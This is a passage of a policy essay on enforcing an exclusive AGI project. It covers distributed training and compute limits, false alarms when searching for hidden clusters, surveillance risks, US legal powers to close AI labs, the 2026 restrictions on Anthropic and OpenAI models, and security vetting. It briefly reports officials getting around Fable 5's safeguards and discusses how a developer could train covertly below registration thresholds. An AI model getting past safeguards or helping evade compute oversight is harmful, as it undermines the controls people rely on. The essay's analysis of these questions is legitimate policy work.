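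Training methods might improve more slowly under an international halt that restricts research. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes they would improve by only 50% a year, in which case the compute needed for training would take 5.7 years to fall tenfold. An exclusive project would benefit less from this slowdown, because its own improvements would leak and make its rivals harder to find.

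### Training spread over many sites

A large training run doesn't necessarily need a large building. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine compressed updates.

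*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own data centres, as several frontier developers have already done, from volunteers who pool their computers over the internet. The companies' sites are easy to see. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* discusses linking data centres near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare, and each of these sites would be far larger than the smallest that satellites can find.

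Companies also have innocent reasons to improve distributed training. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team trained models on loosely linked groups of chips that did not wait for one another, so that broken chips would not halt the whole run. The models performed about as well as those trained the usual way. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, 16 such groups spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single tightly linked system. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

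Separate institutions can also train a model together. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos, jointly continued training Meta's Llama models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights. The method lets each laboratory keep restricted data on its own site.

Volunteer projects are much smaller. The table compares four of them with a run of 10^26 FLOP, using the common estimate that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

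| Run | Hardware | Weights | Tokens | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1/1,700 |
| Psyche Consilience | Approved participants over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1/350 |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants with eight B200s each | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1/200 |
| Orion-100B | 48 single A100s in five data centres | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 1/150,000 |

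Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these as a finished model. Anyone with suitable hardware could join its training (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, but did worse than Llama on several other tests. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

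Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but its run was a test of the training system. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that it trained at about 65% of the speed of equivalent chips in one data centre, which is surprisingly good for chips linked over the open internet. The developers stopped the run after two days because of the cost, when the model had been trained on about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. Neither run used home computers, though Cruz hopes to add them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, finds promising early results mainly for models with a few billion weights.

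At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs distributed over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier runs. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips to do so this decade. Even Folding@home, the largest project to borrow home computers for simulating proteins, could at its peak have performed only about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly as many as GPT-4's training run used.

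Spreading training across sites also wastes some computing power. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight reduced performance as much as cutting computing power by a third, and estimates that a run across 10,000 sites might need six times as many operations.

But people who fear AI reaching a fixed level of ability have less time than these comparisons suggest. If training runs over the internet kept growing 20-fold a year while methods improved threefold, their effective compute would grow 60-fold a year and match the late-2025 frontier in under two years, ignoring the efficiency lost by distributing the training. The runs themselves would have to become about 160 times larger, and Epoch AI thinks they could grow 50 to 5,000 times.

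Volunteer projects are also easy to discover, because they have to recruit. Covenant-72B coordinated its participants through a public blockchain. Each participant used eight B200s, which have about as much computing power as 18 H100s, so each would have been over the limit of 16 H100-equivalent chips.

A secret training run by a single organisation would be harder to catch. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed any existing or proposed training limit using sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, though spreading the work out might roughly triple the cost. The estimates for the largest runs are very uncertain. Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, ordinary detective work and a registration rule that counts memory as well as computing power. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic. Distributed training is therefore a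 poor justification for reading everyone's traffic, which would be extremely intrusive and would probably fail to find the developers responsible.

### How many innocent people the search would reach

Even a good test produces many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose that five of 20,000 data centres hide a forbidden cluster, and that a test of cooling and power use flags 95% of the hidden clusters and 2% of the innocent sites. It would flag four or five of the clusters and about 400 innocent sites (2% of 19,995), so only about one in 85 searches of flagged sites would find a cluster.

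If the same five clusters could be anywhere among a million business customers, the test would be as accurate as before but would flag about 20,000 innocent customers, and only one search in about 4,200 would find a cluster.

A second test of the same quality would cut the 20,000 to 400 and still find four or five of the clusters if the two tests' errors were unrelated, but often they would be related. A cold store has heavy cooling and draws power all night, so both tests would probably flag it, and inspectors who repeated the exercise every year would keep returning to the same cold stores. If the errors instead fell at random each year, inspectors using the first test alone would search almost a tenth of the million customers within five years.

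Many of these searches could be mild. An official might ask a company to explain its electricity bill, look at a photograph of its refrigeration plant and close the file. Cases that can't be settled by correspondence are more troubling, because somebody then has to go inside and perhaps examine the computers.

At a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the enforcer would mostly visit large industrial sites, whose owners are used to inspections and can afford lawyers. At around 1,000, the searches start to touch private life, because they reach hospitals and hotels that hold records about patients and guests. At 100, almost any medium-sized business could be a suspect. At around 16, the capacity of about 50 gaming cards, homes become suspect too. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis, so it omits most of the searches that would be hardest to justify.

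How intrusive the search must be therefore depends heavily on how long the project takes. If a dangerous training run takes 10,000 chips today and the project succeeds within two years, inspectors might never need to look much beyond industry. If a more cautious project took seven years, they would need to look for clusters of about five chips by the end, unless progress in training methods slowed down. Some people want a monopoly so that its developers can take their time, but that extra time would require a more intrusive search.

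### Turnkey totalitarianism

Turnkey totalitarianism is the danger that a government builds a surveillance system for a limited purpose and a later ruler uses it for total control with little extra work. Most of the work is in setting up the sensors, databases, trained staff and legal powers. Once these exist, the ruler may only have to order the staff to look for dissidents instead of data centres.

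The danger depends on what the system collects. A list of chip serial numbers would be almost useless to a dictator. Household electricity records are more useful, because they show when people are at home, and lists of researchers with notes of their interviews are more useful still. Combining such sources, as Scher and colleagues propose, makes a search much more accurate but also makes the collection more useful to anyone who later wants to watch people.

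Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes the extreme case, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where an officer can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers for abuse.

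He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 a person a year, monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks it might save money overall by preventing ordinary crime. The $140 is an assumption about future technology, and the total leaves out what people would lose by living under such surveillance.

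Bostrom acknowledges some of those losses. He writes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on all of life, and that people who knew everything they said was on record might become guarded and conventional. He also warns that a world government could become a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology captured it, nobody elsewhere could show that another way of living worked better.

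*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticises Bostrom's surveillance scheme as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A reader replied that Bostrom presents the benefits of surveillance as only one consideration and would agree that totalitarianism is a danger. The author conceded that the wording was sloppy. The reader is right about Bostrom, but a government in a crisis might remember his cost estimate but not his warnings.

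*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a fair point against watching everyone for would-be terrorists, but it does little to answer the fear of an AI race. There is a stronger objection to using the scheme for AI. As long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips, only companies and states could do it, so a camera around every neck would mostly record people who could not train a frontier model.

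Bostrom also supposes that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The search of a million businesses would disturb about 4,200 innocent ones for every cluster it found. A search is far less serious than prison, but the businesses searched would not have seen cities destroyed, so they would have less reason to think it was necessary.

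### Whether AI reviewers or private checks would help

An AI reviewer could read a company's records and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation, so that no official saw the rest. Scher and Thiergart think a system both sides trusted could check complicated claims this way, but that this depends on favourable progress in AI. Trust would be harder to get under an exclusive project, because the project would probably have the best AI and the companies under review would be the ones it had put out of business or kept from competing.

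AI also makes surveillance cheaper, which is why Bostrom's scheme is even imaginable. A government that relies on human watchers has to pay them, and some may refuse orders or leak what they know. AI reviewers would remove much of that restraint, but they would still raise false alarms. If the AI in Bostrom's scheme wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would look into the lives of 8,000 innocent people a day.

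Privacy-preserving checks reveal less about what a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe one design that attaches a sealed processor to each chip. The processor compares the chip's memory with the work the owner has declared, and the seal destroys the processor if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Another approach is to repeat part of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Most of the methods in their report need years of development.

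These checks could make a chip register much more acceptable. A hospital or a start-up might willingly declare its servers if the inspectors would never see its data, and every honest declaration leaves fewer unexplained sites to search. But the checks work only on chips the enforcer already knows about, and a developer training a forbidden model has no reason to declare its chips.

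## What closing private rivals would require in law

The American companies at the frontier of AI are easy to find and would probably obey a valid order to stop, but it is doubtful that anyone in the American government now has the legal authority to give one. The United States is a good test case because most of the leading companies are there, its courts can overrule a president, and its government began restricting particular AI models in 2026.

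An order is lawful only if a statute or the Constitution authorizes it. The fairness of the procedure depends on whether the company had notice, whether officials gave reasons, and whether the company could appeal to somebody independent.

### What existing powers allow

Export control is the quickest power to use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send controlled technology abroad. The licensing rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company inside the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national. Officials can impose a requirement by writing to a single company, as they did to Nvidia in 2022. The act exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a company can do little except negotiate or bring a constitutional claim. But export control can hurt a rival project without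 necessarily closing it, because a company with only American customers and staff could go on training larger models.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate scarce materials. A president might use it to direct chips to the exclusive project. To control the civilian market in chips, the president would first have to find that chips were scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs could not otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. The act once let presidents requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The remaining powers are mostly for making companies produce things, and none clearly lets a president order a company to stop.

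Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The emergency must involve a threat that comes largely from abroad, which would be hard to show for a laboratory in San Francisco. The act also has an exception for information, and federal judges relied on it in 2020 to stop President Trump from banning the Chinese-owned app TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a statute banning TikTok unless its owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025.

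The government could also buy its rivals or seize them. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation for private property that it takes for public use. After the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owners were entitled to payment for lost customers as well as for the building and machines. Compensating the owners of a frontier AI company would be far more expensive, since investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025.

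Closing a company can cost the government much less than taking it over. In 1942 the War Production Board shut down most American gold mines so that the miners would dig metals the war effort needed. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken over the mines or used them. An AI company might have a better chance of compensation, since courts now consider how badly a rule damages an investment and whether the owner could have expected it. A company closed in peacetime for the benefit of a competitor would have a stronger claim than the mine owners had.

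A seizure might also destroy much of what the government wanted from the lab. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who did technical work at such a lab for a few years, imagines what would happen if the government forced changes on one. Employees work fewer late nights, several senior researchers leave, and investors grow wary. The government then has to rescue the company and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. This scenario depends partly on staff being able to join a competitor, which California makes easy by refusing to enforce non-compete agreements. If the government had closed the competitors too, staff would have fewer places to go, though jhallard points out that many of the most important researchers are already rich enough not to need a job.

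Secrecy orders would give the government only limited power over a private rival. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, officials can renew it, and an inventor who breaks it risks two years in prison. Inventors can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation, a fairer procedure than export control offers. But an AI company can keep a training method as a trade secret and never apply for a patent. Even if it did apply, an order mainly restricts disclosure, so the company could keep using the method.

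### The steel mills

A president might claim that an emergency justified closing the companies even without a statute. President Truman made a similar claim in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The government gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

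Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president has the most power when acting with Congress's approval, the least when acting against its will, and an uncertain amount when Congress has been silent. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize industries to settle labour disputes, so Jackson put Truman's order in the category where presidential power is weakest.

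A president who closed AI companies by decree would be in a position similar to Truman's, or at best an uncertain one. Stretching an old statute to cover the closure would not help much. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has expressly required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of vast economic importance.

A court victory might still come too late to help a company. Truman left the mills' managers in charge and wanted them to keep producing, but an AI laboratory that closed for eight weeks would lose customers and perhaps staff. Eight weeks is also more than a quarter of the lead that American developers have over Chinese ones. Judges also tend to defer to the president on national security, particularly when the evidence is secret.

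### When a ban on research is a ban on speech

Congress could grant the missing authority, but its laws must respect the First Amendment's protection of speech. A limit on the size of training runs would probably survive a legal challenge because it restricts what people do with computers, regardless of their ideas, and courts are fairly lenient towards laws that burden speech only as a side effect.

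A ban on publishing training methods would be much harder to defend, because it would stop people in advance from communicating particular ideas. Courts presume that such a ban, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a case about encryption software, that computer code can also count as speech.

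Small experiments fall between these cases. Scher and colleagues would forbid some research even if it needs little computing power, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution protects experiments as it protects writing about their results. An American enforcer would therefore have a strong legal case for restricting large clusters but a weak one for restricting knowledge. This weakness matters because better methods keep reducing the number of chips a rival needs.

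### The atomic monopoly at home

The closest American precedent for an exclusive project is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private companies could run plants under contract but could not build a competing atomic industry. The act required the government to compensate owners for property it took.

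The act also made a broad class of information about bombs and nuclear materials secret from the moment it came into existence. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It stayed secret until the commission released it, even if a private citizen had worked it out without seeing a government document. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face life in prison or death.

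This secrecy also excluded Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that their countries would keep cooperating after the war, but most members of Congress did not know of the agreement when they passed the act. The domestic monopoly contributed to Britain's decision in January 1947 to start a rival project and make its own bomb. Britain tested one in 1952 and regained close cooperation with the United States only in 1958.

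The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a good legal model because Congress debated it in public, and it named who was in charge and provided for compensation. But the government already owned the industry in 1946, so there were no private bomb makers to close or customers to cut off. A similar act for AI would end several large businesses that hundreds of millions of people use. Congress began to loosen the atomic monopoly after eight years, when it let private companies own reactors under licence.

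The secrecy rule faced its main test in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and a small magazine called *The Progressive* planned to print his article. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication, and Judge Robert Warren did so in March. He accepted that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's First Amendment rights, but thought that wrongly allowing it might open the way to a nuclear war that would kill everyone and make the right to publish meaningless. He relied partly on secret statements that the editors could not see.

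In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether information can be born secret, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The order had kept the magazine from publishing for six months, but it hadn't kept the information from coming out elsewhere. A government that tried to suppress a training method would face the same difficulty, and many more people would be able to work the method out.

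### The restrictions of 2026

In 2026 the American government used several forms of pressure that an exclusive AGI project might rely on, though it has not tried to create one.

In February the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude, the company's AI. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms, then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. These measures are hard to reconcile, since the Act is for products the military needs and the designation is for suppliers it should avoid. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in court in late June, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models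 to Trump-approved customers*.

Early in June, Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release, if the developers agreed. Officials were still working out the process when Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, which is similar underneath, went only to trusted partners.

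At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to block every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, describes it as the first export control on specific AI models. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for everyone, so Americans lost access too, although the order applied only to foreigners.

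The government cited national security, and officials had reportedly found ways around Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had warned that the model could do serious damage without its safeguards, so the government had a reason to act quickly if they had failed. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, disagreed. He had read an analysis of the research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also posed.

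According to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026), the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on 26 June. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. A small group of known users is easier to trust than the general public, which helps explain the difference. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, only customers the administration had approved, about 20 in all, could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regarded the restriction as temporary and did not want it to become normal.

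By mid-July the government was also approving the lists of partners with which the two companies shared their cybersecurity models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a programme called Gold Eagle, citing a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disputed that.

| Step | Legal basis | Notice | Way to appeal |
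|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation | Procurement law, written mainly with sabotage by foreign adversaries in mind | Public threats beforehand | Federal courts |
| Review before release | Executive order, voluntary for companies | Published order | A company could decline |
| Directive of 12 June | Export control | Officials had raised concerns, but Anthropic had to act at once | Mostly talks with the Commerce Department |
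| Approval of customers | Officially voluntary | Private talks | More talks |

The designation was harsh, but it gave Anthropic a formal decision to challenge. The administration's approval of customers was much milder but worse by these tests. Congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that the administration was choosing company by company who could have the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A court can strike down an order, as the Supreme Court did in *Youngstown*, but it has little to examine when a company agrees to a request it is afraid to refuse. Both companies had good reason to be afraid, since they needed the government's goodwill for future releases and were considering selling shares to the public.

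None of these measures stopped anyone from training a model. Both people who distrust monopolies and people who want one could defend a short delay for a dangerous product. But training at the frontier depends on money from investors and customers. A government that could delay a company's sales whenever it wished could gradually cut off funding to every developer except the one it favoured, without passing a law or paying compensation.

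### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a testing programme and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). The programme would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on congress.wiki. The Senate sent the bill to a committee.

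Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on models trained with 10^25 operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A cluster of 30,000 H100s can perform that many operations in about ten days. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

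After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that employees could also lose the right to work in the industry for ten years.

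Wilkins adds that laboratories would have to give the new department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Courts might narrow that power, because the Fourth Amendment generally requires inspectors to get a warrant for business premises or to give the owner a chance to object before a neutral official. The Supreme Court has made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, and the government would have to persuade it that AI is another.

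The list of forbidden abilities is the weakest part of the bill legally. The bill would ban any system with one "precursor" trait, defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. These traits include deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and greatly accelerating AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate research and hack into computers. If so, the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. The ban covers developing, possessing and funding such systems, and a person could be guilty through recklessness, without intent. A business that had downloaded an open model able to deceive people might also risk prosecution.

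A criminal law must give people fair warning of what it forbids, and a court might find "could lead to" too vague. The limit of 10^25 operations is much clearer. The secretary could change the definition of advanced AI as the technology improved, and so change what people could be imprisoned for. Congress already gives the attorney general a similar power to add drugs to the list of banned substances, and the Supreme Court has accepted a temporary version of that power.

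The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Democrats then won the November elections and will control the next Congress. The bill expires with the current one in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against self-improving AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Trump could veto either bill, and he told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

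The bill would let any company apply for a charter but ban everyone from building superintelligence, so it would not create an exclusive project. To create a monopoly, Congress would have to issue only one charter and exempt its holder from the ban. Many of the bill's supporters would probably object. Sanders wants it partly because he does not trust a handful of executives with such power, and the employees who endorsed it fear superintelligence no matter who builds it.

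The Constitution might be less of an obstacle than those supporters are. It bars Congress from punishing named companies without a trial, so the law would have to set general conditions for the single licence. But courts usually accept any rational reason for favouring one business over another. If the law limited large training runs, let applicants make their case and paid for whatever the government took, judges would probably uphold it even if the losing companies were as careful as the winner.

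## What vetting and loyalty rules would do to the project's staff

When a government closes an AI company, the company's researchers still know how to train a model. An exclusive project would hire some of them and turn others away, and would have to stop both groups from taking what they know to a rival. The American government faced the same problem with nuclear weapons and rockets. Its limits on access to secrets were often reasonable, but its tests of people's beliefs drove out good scientists and caught hardly any spies.

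### How an American security clearance works

A security clearance is permission to see classified information. Candidates must be American citizens, and an agency must sponsor them for a job that needs access, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, a guide for applicants. Candidates fill in a questionnaire about matters such as foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and interviews, and a separate official, the adjudicator, decides whether to grant the clearance. A few agencies add a polygraph test. The government then keeps checking records while the person holds the job.

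The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) sets out 13 guidelines for adjudicators across the government. They cover allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, crime, sexual behaviour and the handling of secrets, among other things. Adjudicators must consider a person's whole life, and few facts disqualify anyone automatically. No country is blacklisted, and dual citizens can qualify. But any doubt counts against the candidate, the reverse of the rule in a criminal trial.

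An agency that refuses or withdraws a clearance normally gives its reasons in writing, and the person can reply and appeal. The appeal can end in reinstatement, a request for more evidence or a final refusal, according to Mondaq's *Understanding the security clearance appeal process*. The guidelines create no right to go to court. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and judges have mostly followed that rule since. A House bill introduced in June 2025 would extend the protections to everyone who needs a clearance and require figures on refusals to be published every year, according to congress.wiki's *Stopping Executive Clearance Unfair Revocation Efforts Act* (2025).

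Getting a security clearance usually takes several months. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office, found that 86% of the timing figures it checked were inaccurate, and that much of what officials told Congress between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was. An exclusive project might have to clear thousands of people at once. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that under existing rules, the government could not bring in outside AI experts fast enough during a crisis.

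AI may shorten the wait for background checks. An official at the agency that conducts about 95% of federal background investigations said some checks now take hours instead of months (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But faster checks can bring mistakes. The Pentagon plans to use AI to vet the professors it funds for ties to China, and experts said research partnerships could confuse the software and cause it to miss real espionage unless humans made the final judgement (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*).

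### Conduct, pressure and opinion

Vetting for conduct and foreign pressure is meant to find people who have mishandled secrets before and may do so again, and researchers whom a foreign government could pressure by threatening their parents or buying up their debts. Testing candidates for the right beliefs gives a much weaker sign of what they will do.

The American vetting guidelines mostly concern people's conduct and vulnerability to pressure. They state that there is "no positive test for allegiance" but list warning signs, such as support for sabotage or espionage. However, the signs also include "association or sympathy" with people who use illegal means to influence the government, which might count against a researcher whose friends had blockaded a data centre.

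Many AI researchers think that nobody should build superintelligence yet, or that it should belong to all humanity. Neither belief puts another country ahead of the United States, but an adjudicator who must resolve every doubt against the candidate might still refuse a security clearance. The project would then lose some of the people most likely to notice that its AI was unsafe.

### Spies and loyalty tests in the atomic age

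General Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments, so that most workers knew only what their own jobs required. At Oak Ridge, women adjusted dials on machines without being told that the machines enriched uranium. Army agents opened mail, tapped telephones and followed leading scientists. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on open discussion among the scientists because their problems were closely connected.

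At least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and the Army caught none of them during the war. The most damaging was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team. British officials had cleared him, although they had received a report that he was a communist, and the Americans accepted that clearance. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he approached the Soviets, later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. An exclusive AGI project could give its staff the same motive.

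Fuchs is the best argument for asking staff about their politics. But the same test would have excluded Oppenheimer, who had many communist friends and relatives. Groves overruled his security officers in 1943 and had Oppenheimer cleared because he thought Oppenheimer was essential to the project.

After the war the government tested opinions on a much larger scale. President Truman's order of March 1947 required a loyalty check on every federal employee. By 1953 the government had checked about 4.7 million people and fully investigated about 26,000. It dismissed or refused to hire about 560 of them, while nearly 7,000 resigned or withdrew their applications. Seth Richardson, who headed the programme's review board, told senators in 1950 that the FBI had found no evidence of espionage in any case. But Soviet intelligence had shut down many of its American networks after defections in 1945,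 so there may have been few spies left to catch, and nobody can count the people the programme deterred.

President Eisenhower replaced the programme in April 1953 with an order that covered drinking, sexual behaviour and general reliability as well as loyalty. By late 1954 officials reported removing about 6,900 "security risks", of whom about 2,600 were dismissed and the rest resigned. Agencies also used the order for many years to dismiss gay employees. The order is still one of the legal bases of the current guidelines, although they now forbid discrimination based on sexual orientation.

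### Oppenheimer and Qian

Oppenheimer lost his clearance after becoming an influential critic of nuclear policy. In 1949 he had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953 and held a hearing the following spring. His lawyers could not see some of the secret documents the commission's lawyer used, and the FBI tapped their conversations with Oppenheimer.

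The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed it. In June 1954 the commission upheld the result by four votes to one. Its majority said it had relied not on his advice about the bomb but on his character and associations, including lies he told security officers in 1943. The only scientist on each body voted for him. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have kept his clearance.

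The government had some real evidence of misconduct by Oppenheimer, but it mixed that evidence with objections to his policy views, so nobody can tell which decided the case. A dissenter on an AGI project would have reason to fear the same treatment.

Qian Xuesen's case shows the risk of rejecting a scientist who has somewhere else to go. Qian came from China to study in 1935, helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and advised the American military on rockets. In 1950 the Army withdrew his clearance because the FBI believed he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him for about two weeks. The government ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years, hoping his knowledge would go out of date.

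The United States finally let Qian Xuesen, one of the world's best rocket scientists, leave for its rival China in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held there. He became head of China's new missile academy the next year. China launched its first ballistic missile, a copy of a Soviet one, in 1960, and one with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. China had Soviet help and other capable engineers, so it would probably have built missiles without him, but more slowly.

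The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) similarly argues that a researcher denied a government grant on security grounds still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere. An exclusive project would make this problem worse, because an AI researcher who fails one company's checks today can join another, but under a monopoly they could do no lawful frontier work anywhere in the territory.

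### Scientists who left during the China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. It ended the programme in February 2022, after complaints that many cases were about failures to disclose Chinese ties on grant forms and had little to do with spying. *MIT Technology Review* identified 148 defendants and found that nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors dropped several cases against academics, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT.

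Departures of China-born scientists working in the United States rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, according to Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. Some would have gone anyway, because China was offering better laboratories and pay, and the pandemic disrupted many careers. But *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had felt pressure to leave the country. About nine in ten still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

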